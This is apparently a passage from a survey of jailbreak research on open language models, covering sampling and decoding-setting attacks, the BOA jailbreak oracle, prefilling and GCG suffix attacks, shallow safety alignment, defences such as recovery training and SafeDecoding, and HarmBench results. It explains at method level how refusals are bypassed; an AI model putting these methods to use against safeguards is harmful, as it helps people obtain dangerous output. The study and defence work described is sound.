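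On Llama 3.1, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1 per cent at a temperature of 0 to 23.6 per cent at 1. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the changes at 0 probably come from small differences in the computer's arithmetic and from inconsistent judging. Yet average compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0 per cent, which Larsen suggests may be because the answers were less coherent.

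The model seemed to have no settled response to most of the unstable requests. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89 per cent were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Some of the reported instability therefore comes from requests to reproduce songs or passages from books, rather than the dangerous requests people usually associate with jailbreaks.

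Howard and colleagues tested seven open models at temperatures up to 2, drawing ten samples for each prompt at each temperature. About half of their 2,650 prompts were harmful. Like Yuan and colleagues, they measured how often each model still refused the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9 per cent of single samples were still coherent refusals. The lowest rate was 84.0 per cent, for Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts.

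The average failure rate is also a poor guide to repeated attempts. At a temperature of 1, about 1.3 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's samples were no longer coherent refusals. If every prompt had carried the same risk, ten samples per prompt would have produced at least one failure on about 12 per cent of prompts. But the model gave a coherent non-refusal to only 3.2 per cent of prompts, so the failures must have clustered on a few of them. At a temperature of 2, that share was 15.6 per cent.

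The apparent disagreement between these studies comes largely from which requests they counted. Yuan and Howard began with refusals, so they could only see refusals turn into compliance. Xie and Larsen also counted requests that the model had been willing to answer, which sampling can turn into refusals by chance. The range of settings also matters. Up to a temperature of 1, sampling seems to have little effect on the average compliance rate but makes individual refusals less dependable. Above 1, refusals fail more often, as long as the text stays coherent.

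Some lost refusals are improvements, because Howard and colleagues' set of refused prompts includes harmless ones that the model had refused by mistake. They also tested prompts that models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of the new answers were harmful, depending on the model.

There is less evidence on models that reason before they answer. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in the five Qwen and Gemma models that supported it. Xie and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, but only at temperature 1, because OpenAI did not let customers change it.

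### The jailbreak oracle

Drawing ten or fifty samples will usually miss a harmful answer that the model gives once in a million attempts. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, propose searching for such answers directly. Their "jailbreak oracle" is a procedure that settles whether any harmful answer above a chosen likelihood exists, given a model, a request, a set of decoding settings and a judge. In symbols, it looks for a response $r$ to the request $x$ such that

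$$\Pr(r \mid x) \ge \tau(|r|) \quad \text{and} \quad c(r,x) = 1$$

where $|r|$ is the length of the response in tokens and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a jailbreak. The probability depends on the model and the decoding settings.

The threshold $\tau$ has to shrink as answers get longer, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. Lin and colleagues therefore set it relative to typical answers:

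$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \, L_n$$

Here $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of an answer, which they estimated from harmless requests. They usually set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, so a harmful answer could be up to 10,000 times less likely than a typical answer of the same length.

The threshold applies to one exact text, so Lin and colleagues oversimplify when they describe it as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. If a typical 100-token answer has a probability of one in ten billion, a harmful answer could qualify at one in 100 trillion, and nobody would expect to see that wording twice. How often the model gives some harmful answer depends on how many such texts there are, which the oracle doesn't count because it stops when it finds one.

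Greedy decoding gives only one answer to each prompt, so checking for a jailbreak is trivial. With top-k sampling at k = 10, there are $10^{20}$ possible answers of 20 tokens. Lin and colleagues' program, BOA, first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is a jailbreak, it searches the tree of possible continuations, using a judge model's scores for partial answers to choose which branch to extend next. For the first 20 tokens, it gives unlikely tokens the same chance as likely ones, because safety training acts mainly on the start of an answer.

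The program ran for up to ten minutes on each of 128 harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9), it found a jailbreak for 24.2 per cent of them. Ordinary sampling found one for 11.7 per cent after processing the same number of tokens. When Lin and colleagues replaced top-p with top-k, the search succeeded on more than 90 per cent of requests, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20. For 30 of the 128 requests, the search found no jailbreak at the default settings but found one under every alternative.

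The two-token example shows why the methods differ so much. When a refusal is nearly certain, top-p leaves no other choice, while top-k with k = 5 always leaves four alternatives. Most of those alternatives remain very unlikely and ordinary sampling would seldom pick them, so a user who switches to top-k will not necessarily get harmful answers nine times in ten. The result concerns what a determined search can reach, which makes it compatible with the small changes in average compliance that Xie and Larsen found.

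A failed search is weak evidence of safety. On Llama 3.1 8B at the default settings, the program ran out of time on 69.5 per cent of the requests. It searched every possibility above the threshold and found nothing for only about 6 per cent, or eight requests. Even those results depend on the threshold. When Lin and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to one in 100 million, the success rate rose from 12.5 to 31.3 per cent.

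Llama 2 7B resisted jailbreaks best of the eight models in the main test. Search found jailbreaks for 7.0 per cent of the requests, and ordinary sampling found them for 3.9 per cent. But an appendix comparing several judges gives rates of 35 to 70 per cent for the same model, and Lin and colleagues do not explain the gap. None of the appendix rates equals a whole number of requests out of 128, so they probably come from a different, smaller set. The low rates in the main test suggest that Llama 2-Chat's refusals are unusually firm at its default settings, but it would be unwise to rely on them given the discrepancy.

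Decoding also affects how well suffix attacks appear to work. Lin and colleagues tested prompts that a variant of GCG had optimised against Llama 3.1. The success rate was 25.0 per cent with greedy decoding and 39.1 per cent with the search. Benchmarks that use greedy decoding, such as HarmBench, would record the lower figure. The suffix doesn't account for all of the higher figure, since the search succeeded on 24.2 per cent of requests without one.

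Training can make a model much less sensitive to these settings. Lin and colleagues also tested a model trained with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal activations. The search found no jailbreaks at the default settings, and with top-k of 5 it found them for only 2.3 per cent of requests.

### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, a countermeasure that needs no retraining. It uses the model's greedy answer to decide whether to sample at high temperature. The software starts a draft with greedy decoding and, after each token, compares it with a list of refusal openings, some learned from that model's past refusals. If the draft no longer fits any opening, the software discards it and samples a new answer to the original request at the high temperature. If the draft still fits an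 opening when it ends, the user receives that refusal.

Most drafts that are not refusals fail the comparison within a few tokens, so the check added only 2.2 to 4.3 per cent to the median time for such requests. Because the draft is discarded, the new answer has the same range of possible wordings as it would without the gate, which matters to anyone using a high temperature for variety.

At a temperature of 2, the method raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9 to 98.3 per cent. Its effect is larger on repeated attempts, because an attacker who asks again normally gets the same greedy refusal. The table shows the share of refused prompts that produced a coherent non-refusal in at least one of ten samples.

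| Model | Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | Ordinary sampling, temperature 2 | Refusal-gated decoding, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |

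The remaining failures come mostly from refusals with unusual wording. The gate missed 20 per cent of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, compared with 2.5 per cent of Llama 3.1's, and sent those prompts on to ordinary sampling. Howard and colleagues also built a version with a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the greedy answer will be a refusal. This version was faster, adding at most 0.5 per cent to the median time, and about as accurate.

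The method preserves the model's behavior under greedy decoding, including its mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Like a perplexity filter, it helps only if whoever runs the model installs it. It doesn't block harmful requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding, so it doesn't stop a successful GCG suffix, which makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

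## Why the first few words of an answer matter

GCG searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, and sampling can produce such an opening by chance. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation for why the opening matters so much. They argue that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of Llama 2-Chat's answers and left its later predictions close to those of the untuned base model, which they call shallow safety alignment. Such a model refuses reliably when its answer opens with a refusal, but may continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

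### Where training changed the model

To test the claim, Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model, and did the same for Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. They measured the gap between two models' next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chat model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the base model's. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It grows when the chat model assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the base model.

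Suppose a developer trains a cookery model to decline requests for soup recipes, and only two tokens can open the answer. The base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.20 and "First" 0.80, while the chat model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.20}+0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.80}\approx 1.54$$

Now suppose the model has already started a recipe and the next token must be "leeks" or "onions". The base model gives these probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the chat model 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence is only about 0.006, so training hardly affects how the model continues a recipe, although it has changed whether the model starts one.

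Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had undone. At each position in the answer, they gave the chat model and the base model the same instruction and preceding tokens, then computed the divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

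This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Chat training also changes tone and format, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had found a similar fading in ordinary answers. Some of the pattern may arise because any two related models make more similar predictions after a long stretch of existing text.

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues tested refusal openings on the base Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests, but the rate fell to 2.1 per cent when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Other refusal openings lowered it to between 5 and 16 per cent. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to help. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.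 On the same benchmark, 96.1 per cent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers started with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model produces, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal will rarely produce a harmful opening and learn to recover from it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training signal is concentrated on early tokens and weakens as the answer goes on.

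Fine-tuning provides more direct evidence, because it lets researchers protect particular token positions from change. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, it complied with 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, up from 1.5 per cent. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens heavily and later changes only lightly, the rate was 4.6 per cent. With a light penalty at every position, it was 86.2 per cent. The early positions mattered, but the 4.6 per cent result also depended on raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Without that step, the model complied with 29.1 per cent of harmful requests.

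### Answers that start without a refusal

Prefilling supplies the first words of an answer, and the model generates only the rest. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of each harmful HEx-PHI answer and let it continue. They left the system prompt empty, which generally makes the attack more successful. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

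The rate was close to zero with no opening supplied. Five tokens raised it to 42.1 per cent and ten to 51.5 per cent. It then levelled off, at 56.1 per cent for 20 tokens and 57.0 per cent for 40. These results fit the claim well, since most of the protection disappears within the first few tokens and a longer opening adds little.

Even at the plateau, after 40 harmful tokens, more than four in ten answers did not receive the top score. Safety training that reaches later positions may explain some of these. But the base model, which has no safety training, also fell short of the top score on nearly a third of requests when it wrote its own openings. Qi and colleagues do not report how the base model scored with harmful openings, so it is unclear how much protection, if any, remains.

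In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) used the same requests and answers with a different judge model and found lower success rates. Openings of 10 to 40 tokens succeeded on 33 to 35 per cent of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and on 25 to 32 per cent against the 13-billion-parameter version. The exact rate evidently depends on the test, but both teams found a large rise from near zero.

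Models released since Llama 2 have the same weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that prefilling produced harmful answers from all 50 open-weight models tested, often with success rates above 95 per cent.

### How much shallow alignment explains

Prefilling is the attack that the theory explains most completely. The attacker changes nothing except the opening tokens, and the refusals largely disappear.

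The theory explains why one unlikely draw can matter in sampling. If the first token is a complying one and the model cannot recover, the rest of the answer tends to comply too. The theory does not predict how often such a token will be drawn. Qi and colleagues tested 20 temperatures (none above 1), nine values of top-k and 20 of top-p. They counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful, and the success rate on HEx-PHI was 54.9 per cent. If they changed one setting at a time, they made 49 attempts per request. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of only about 1.6 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce that result, so much of the attack's apparent strength comes from repetition.

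Shallow alignment explains less about GCG. It accounts for why a short affirmative opening is a good enough target for the search, but not why a near-gibberish suffix makes that opening likely or why the same suffix might work on another model. The suffix also stays in the model's input for the whole answer, so it could weaken later refusals.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, observed that refusal words often remain among the most likely first tokens during a successful attack, even though an agreeable word has become more likely. This supports the idea that whether the model refuses or complies is decided at the start of its answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), however, traces shallow alignment to models' broader tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, and argues that this tendency makes them vulnerable to more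 than attacks on the opening.

### Training on recovery

If the trouble is that models never learn to recover from a bad start, the obvious repair is to teach them. Qi and colleagues built training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. For a request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, the training raises

$$\log p(r \mid x,\,h_{\le k})$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In half of the cases $k$ was 0, which makes the example an ordinary refusal. In the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is abrupt and no person would naturally write it.

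They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 such sets of request, answer and refusal. To preserve its usefulness, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers. The per-token divergence from the base model then rose at later positions, as they intended. They ran each attack on both the original and the retrained model, and the success rates are given as percentages.

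| Attack | Test set | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Changed sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changed sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

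Recovery training stopped nearly all short prefilling attacks but only halved GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI. The GCG test was demanding because Qi and colleagues ran ten new searches against each model and averaged the three most successful runs. They did this partly because some searches failed altogether. The remaining successes show that a suffix can still defeat a model that has learned to recover from harmful openings.

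The results for sampling are harder to interpret. Half the recovery examples were plain refusals, which could have made the model more likely to start with a refusal without making it safer beyond the first few words. Qi and colleagues do not report a model trained only on the plain refusals, so some of the gain against sampling, and perhaps against GCG, may come from those examples. This explanation fits prefilling poorly, because the attacker has already replaced the first words.

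On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the training lowered the win rate only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues found larger losses in usefulness when they applied the same kind of training to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model refused 29.6 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 20.0 per cent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 15.9 to 11.6 per cent.

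Qi and colleagues had to add recovery training to a finished model because Meta's alignment data and training pipeline are not public. They consider this worse than including it from the start. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before it replies. It reports that the effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, even though training had also strengthened the reply itself.

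### Reweighting the first tokens

SafeDecoding, the method of Xu and colleagues, strengthens refusals at the opening instead of teaching the model to recover later. It begins with a copy of the model, called the expert, which Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. Both models then score the next token. The software takes the tokens that rank highly with both and gives each a new score:

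$$P(t)=p(t)+\alpha\big(p'(t)-p(t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original model's probability for token $t$, $p'$ is the expert's, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to amplify the difference between them. The software rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3. Suppose that the original cookery model gives "First" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.20, and the expert gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The new score for "First" is $0.80+3(0.60-0.80)=0.20$, and "Sorry" gets 0.80. The expert still gave a higher probability to starting the recipe, but its shift towards refusing was large enough for the formula to put "Sorry" ahead. On a harmless request, the two models should mostly give similar probabilities, so the formula changes little.

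The software does this for only the first two tokens and then decodes normally. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced the success rate of GCG from 32 to 0 per cent and that of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, from 18 to 4 per cent. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.38 to 6.07 out of 10, and generation took 3 per cent longer per token.

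Xu and colleagues measured these rates by searching for refusal phrases, a method that misses responses that refuse at first and then comply. They report that 31 of 250 responses did this. For GCG on Llama 2-Chat, though, GPT-4 also gave the answers the lowest possible average harmfulness score, which makes the zero success rate more credible. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly, or a few examples of refusals, to the prompt also reduced GCG's success rate to zero, so the result isn't unique to SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues expect attackers to look for ways around their method, and testing it against a suffix found without the defence in place gives little evidence of how it would handle one designed to defeat it.

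SafeDecoding's benefit also depends on the model choosing its own opening, because that is where the method strengthens refusals. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first ten tokens of the answer, succeeded on 33.9 per cent of requests with SafeDecoding and 33.0 per cent without it. SafeDecoding also made the model refuse 28.4 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

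### Protecting the rest of the answer

Wang and colleagues gave recovery training to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and ran it alongside Llama 2-Chat to get the benefit of that training without retraining the larger model. TinyLlama proposes several tokens at a time, and Llama 2-Chat checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. This technique is called speculative sampling.

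The method also treats disagreement between the models as a warning. The software counts how many of TinyLlama's proposed tokens are accepted in each group of seven. If most are, it relies mainly on tokens that both models rank highly, and uses Llama 2-Chat's choices when TinyLlama's candidates don't include Llama 2-Chat's best ones. If few are, it allows the top tokens of either model and gives TinyLlama more weight, so a refusal can appear even when Llama 2-Chat assigns it a low probability.

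The table compares the defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures are percentages, except in the last row, which gives time per token relative to the undefended model.

| Measure | No defence | SafeDecoding | Recovery training | Speculative safety-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling success, 10 tokens | 33.0 | 33.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Prefilling success, 20 tokens | 34.2 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
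| Prefilling success, 40 tokens | 34.6 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20.0 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 20.8 |
| GSM8K score | 15.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Time per token | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Speculative safety-aware decoding gave nearly the same protection as recovery training with far fewer additional false refusals. The weaker small model still reduced performance, especially for Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose GSM8K score fell from 32.3 to 26.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not test a larger Llama 2 model. The method also requires both models to use the same vocabulary. Attacks have also used small models to steer a larger Llama 2-Chat during decoding.

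The table also shows that prefilling succeeds more often against both of the deeper defences as the opening gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens, far beyond the 100 used in recovery training. Models trained to recover refused only about 40 per cent of the time after a 500-token opening, and ordinary chat models almost never refused. So recovery training moved the point of failure further into the answer but did not remove it.

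Zhang and colleagues found that they could restore refusals partway through an answer by inserting the markers that normally open the model's turn. Their simpler defence does this at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, on a temporary copy of the conversation. If the model starts to refuse within the next 20 tokens, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer. The defence needs no training, but it depends on how well the model refuses.

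A second version feeds the model's internal activations at the inserted markers to a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. It detected nearly all the harmful answers at every length tested, with few false alarms on harmless tasks. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced the success rates of PAIR and a related rewriting attack to zero. For models with 8 billion parameters, each check took about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length.

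The word "shallow" does not fully describe these results. Llama 2-Chat's activations can still separate harmful from harmless answers long after its output has stopped reflecting the difference. The refusal direction, a direction in those activations that tracks whether the model will refuse, is another sign that safety training left internal traces. Late in an answer, the model may not reliably use the distinction between harmful and harmless answers to choose the next token.

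The near-perfect detection rates may somewhat overstate how well the classifier recognizes harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues trained it on harmful text from a GPT model with its safety training removed, and made the long test openings in the same way. The classifier could therefore have learned some of that model's style along with harmfulness. But it also succeeds against rewriting attacks, in which the model under attack writes the harmful answer itself, and this suggests that style is not the whole explanation.

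The defence also lets some harmful text through before each check. The classifier version needs access to internal activations, which some hosted services do not give their customers. Zhang and colleagues concede that neither version can secure a model that users run on their own machines, which is also true of perplexity filters and refusal-gated decoding.

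## How Llama 2-Chat ranked on HarmBench

The studies described so far used different requests, judges and attack budgets, so we cannot rank models by comparing their success rates. Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in February 2024 to make such comparisons possible. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, 24 of them open, under the same conditions. On average, the three Llama 2-Chat models resisted the attacks better than any other open model, but GCG still made each of them comply with roughly a third of the requests.

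### What the benchmark contains

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, each written as a request that a model should refuse. Llama 2-Chat was tested on 400 of them, because the other 110 include images, which it cannot read. Half of the 400 are standard behaviours, which are short requests much like the ones in AdvBench. Another 100 are contextual, meaning that the request refers to an accompanying passage of text. The last 100 ask for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics or a long passage from a book.

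Mazeika and colleagues wrote the behaviours by hand, guided by a summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They tried to leave out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, and to include some where a language model would help a wrongdoer more than a search engine could. As a small check, one of them took 20 random requests from each of several benchmarks and searched Google for up to ten minutes for an answer to each. The search succeeded for half of the AdvBench requests and none of HarmBench's contextual ones.

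### Fixing the answer length and the judge

Before HarmBench, researchers capped models' answers at different lengths and often judged them by searching for refusal phrases. Suppose an overcautious cookery model is asked for a soup recipe, lists two ingredients, then apologises and stops after 80 tokens. If the answer is cut off at 50 tokens, it counts as compliance because the apology is missing. Under HarmBench's fixed limit of 512 tokens, the apology is included and the same answer counts as a refusal. Because of effects like this, Mazeika and colleagues call comparisons between earlier papers "effectively meaningless".

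HarmBench also replaces the phrase list with a trained judge, a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. In each of 15 rounds, they gathered 10,000 to 15,000 answers from various chat models, picked out the ones that GPT-4 and the current judge classified differently, and added them to the training data. They didn't use GPT-4 itself as the judge because OpenAI could change or withdraw it, which would make the measurements impossible to repeat. The judge is publicly available as the Center for AI Safety's *HarmBench Llama 2 13b cls*.

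The judge agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of answers, compared with 88 per cent for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 70 per cent for AdvBench's phrase list. The phrase list classified only 28 per cent of random harmless paragraphs correctly, presumably because it counts any text without a refusal phrase as compliance. The new judge classified 98 per cent of them correctly.

The judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result is faulty, such as a program with errors. This is meant to separate a model's compliance from its competence. The exception is copyright requests, for which a separate program checks whether the answer overlaps with the protected text. A model that tries to comply but has not memorised the text therefore looks safe, because the attack is counted as a failure.

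Because all models answer with greedy decoding, HarmBench's ranking covers only attacks on the prompt.

### Success rates on the open models

The table gives the percentage of the 400 text behaviours on which each attack succeeded. The first row is a baseline, the request with no attack. AutoDAN here is a method that evolves human-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, not the gradient search for readable suffixes of the same name described earlier. Zephyr 7B is an open chat model whose makers trained it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful answers.

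| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 2 70B Chat | Vicuna 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 24.3 | 65.8 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 39.0 | 66.0 |
| AutoDAN | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 66.0 | 75.0 |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 18.9 | 32.9 |
| Zero-shot (a model writes the prompt) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 27.2 | 60.0 |
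| Few-shot (the same, with examples) | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 42.3 | 62.0 |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request repeatedly) | 9.3 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 53.5 | 58.8 |
| TAP (the same, with branching) | 9.3 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 51.0 | 66.5 |
| TAP prompts written against GPT-4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 59.8 | 69.3 |
| PEZ (suffix search) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 19.8 | 62.5 |
| GBDA (suffix search) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 62.8 |
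| UAT (suffix search) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 19.3 | 62.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.3 | 16.3 | 20.5 | 56.3 | 60.5 |
| GCG, one suffix per request | 32.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 65.5 | 69.5 |
| GCG, universal suffix | 21.2 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| GCG, universal suffix from four models | 19.7 | 16.4 | 22.1 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| Mean of the 16 rows | 8.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 42.8 | 62.3 |

Llama 2-Chat's lead is clearest on attacks that people could write or that start from human-written text. Human-written jailbreaks worked on 0.8 per cent of requests to the 7-billion-parameter model, no better than asking directly. AutoDAN was the most successful attack on Vicuna and Zephyr and one of the least successful on all three Llama models. Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat against its own testers' prompts, and this seems to have helped the model resist jailbreaks that other people wrote.

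GCG did much better and was the only attack in the table to succeed more than 30 per cent of the time on any Llama model. This fits the earlier suspicion that red-teaming by hand would miss strings that an automated search finds.

The low rates for the rewriting attacks may understate how effective these attacks can be. PAIR, TAP and PAP originally used closed models to write or score prompts. Mazeika and colleagues substituted Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to save money, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened the attacks. The rates for TAP prompts written against GPT-4 can't be used to tell whether it did, because those prompts were not adapted to Llama 2-Chat.

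Zephyr complied with 65.8 per cent of plain requests (first row), and GCG's suffix raised that only slightly, to 69.5 per cent. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model, the suffix raised compliance from 0.8 to 32.5 per cent. GCG therefore had a far larger effect on Llama 2-Chat than on Zephyr, even though Zephyr's final rate was twice as high.

The mean in the last row gives each attack equal weight, so it depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the mean of the 16 rates is 8.4 per cent. Three of the suffix searches hardly work on Llama 2-Chat, and adding more attacks like them would lower the mean without making the model safer. An attacker would use the most effective attack available. The highest rates for the three Llama models are 32.5, 30.0 and 37.5 per cent, against 66.0 for Vicuna and 75.0 for Zephyr. The order is the same as for the means, but the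 gap is much narrower. These figures are still lower bounds, because an attacker can try several methods in turn, and later researchers reported 100 per cent success on Llama 2-Chat with attacks tailored to it.

### Which requests got through

GCG's overall rate hides large differences between the three groups of behaviours.

| GCG success rate (%) | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 2 70B Chat | Vicuna 7B | Zephyr 7B |
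|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (200 requests) | 34.5 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| Contextual (100 requests) | 58.0 | 58.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Copyright (100 requests) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

For the smallest Llama model, that means 69 standard, 58 contextual and 3 copyright requests. The total is 130 out of 400, the 32.5 per cent in the main table.

The copyright requests lower every model's attack success rate. A model that complied with all the other requests but could not recite any protected text would score 75 per cent. Without them, GCG's success rate would be about 42 per cent on Llama 2 7B Chat and 87 per cent on Vicuna. The larger Llama models reproduced protected text slightly more often, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because smaller models cannot reproduce it.

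Vicuna complied more than two and a half times as often as Llama 2 7B Chat on standard behaviours, but less than one and a half times as often on contextual ones. Llama 2-Chat's advantage therefore shrinks on the requests that Mazeika and colleagues consider most useful to a wrongdoer. Across the open models as a whole, they found that attacks succeeded more often on contextual behaviours than on standard ones.

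The contextual requests may be harder to refuse because they resemble ordinary work with a document, while safety training has probably concentrated on short, obviously harmful questions. The results without any attack offer some support for this, since the 70-billion-parameter model complied with none of the standard behaviours and 9 per cent of the contextual ones. HarmBench does not test the explanation directly, for instance by making the same request with and without a document.

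Llama 2-Chat was most vulnerable to requests for misinformation, while Baichuan 2, a family of Chinese models that had also received extensive safety training, was most vulnerable to requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Mazeika and colleagues attributed this to differences in training.

### Model family and model size

Mazeika and colleagues compared six families of models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family, as the GCG results show. Earlier research had suggested that larger models would be harder to jailbreak.

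| Family | GCG success rate at each size (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 32.5 (7B), 30.0 (13B), 37.5 (70B) |
| Orca 2 | 46.0 (7B), 50.7 (13B) |
| Qwen Chat | 59.2 (7B), 62.9 (14B) |
| Koala | 60.5 (7B), 61.8 (13B) |
| Baichuan 2 | 61.5 (7B), 62.3 (13B) |
| Vicuna | 65.5 (7B), 67.0 (13B) |

The rates differ by at most 7.5 points within a model family and by up to 37 points between families. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and methods matter far more than model size.

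Comparing Llama 2-Chat with two of the other families strengthens this conclusion. Orca 2 and the version of Vicuna in HarmBench also started from Meta's base Llama 2, but their developers each trained it in their own way. At 13 billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 30.0 per cent of requests to Llama 2-Chat, 50.7 per cent to Orca 2 and 67.0 per cent to Vicuna. The three models have the same size and the same original weights, so the difference must come from the later training.

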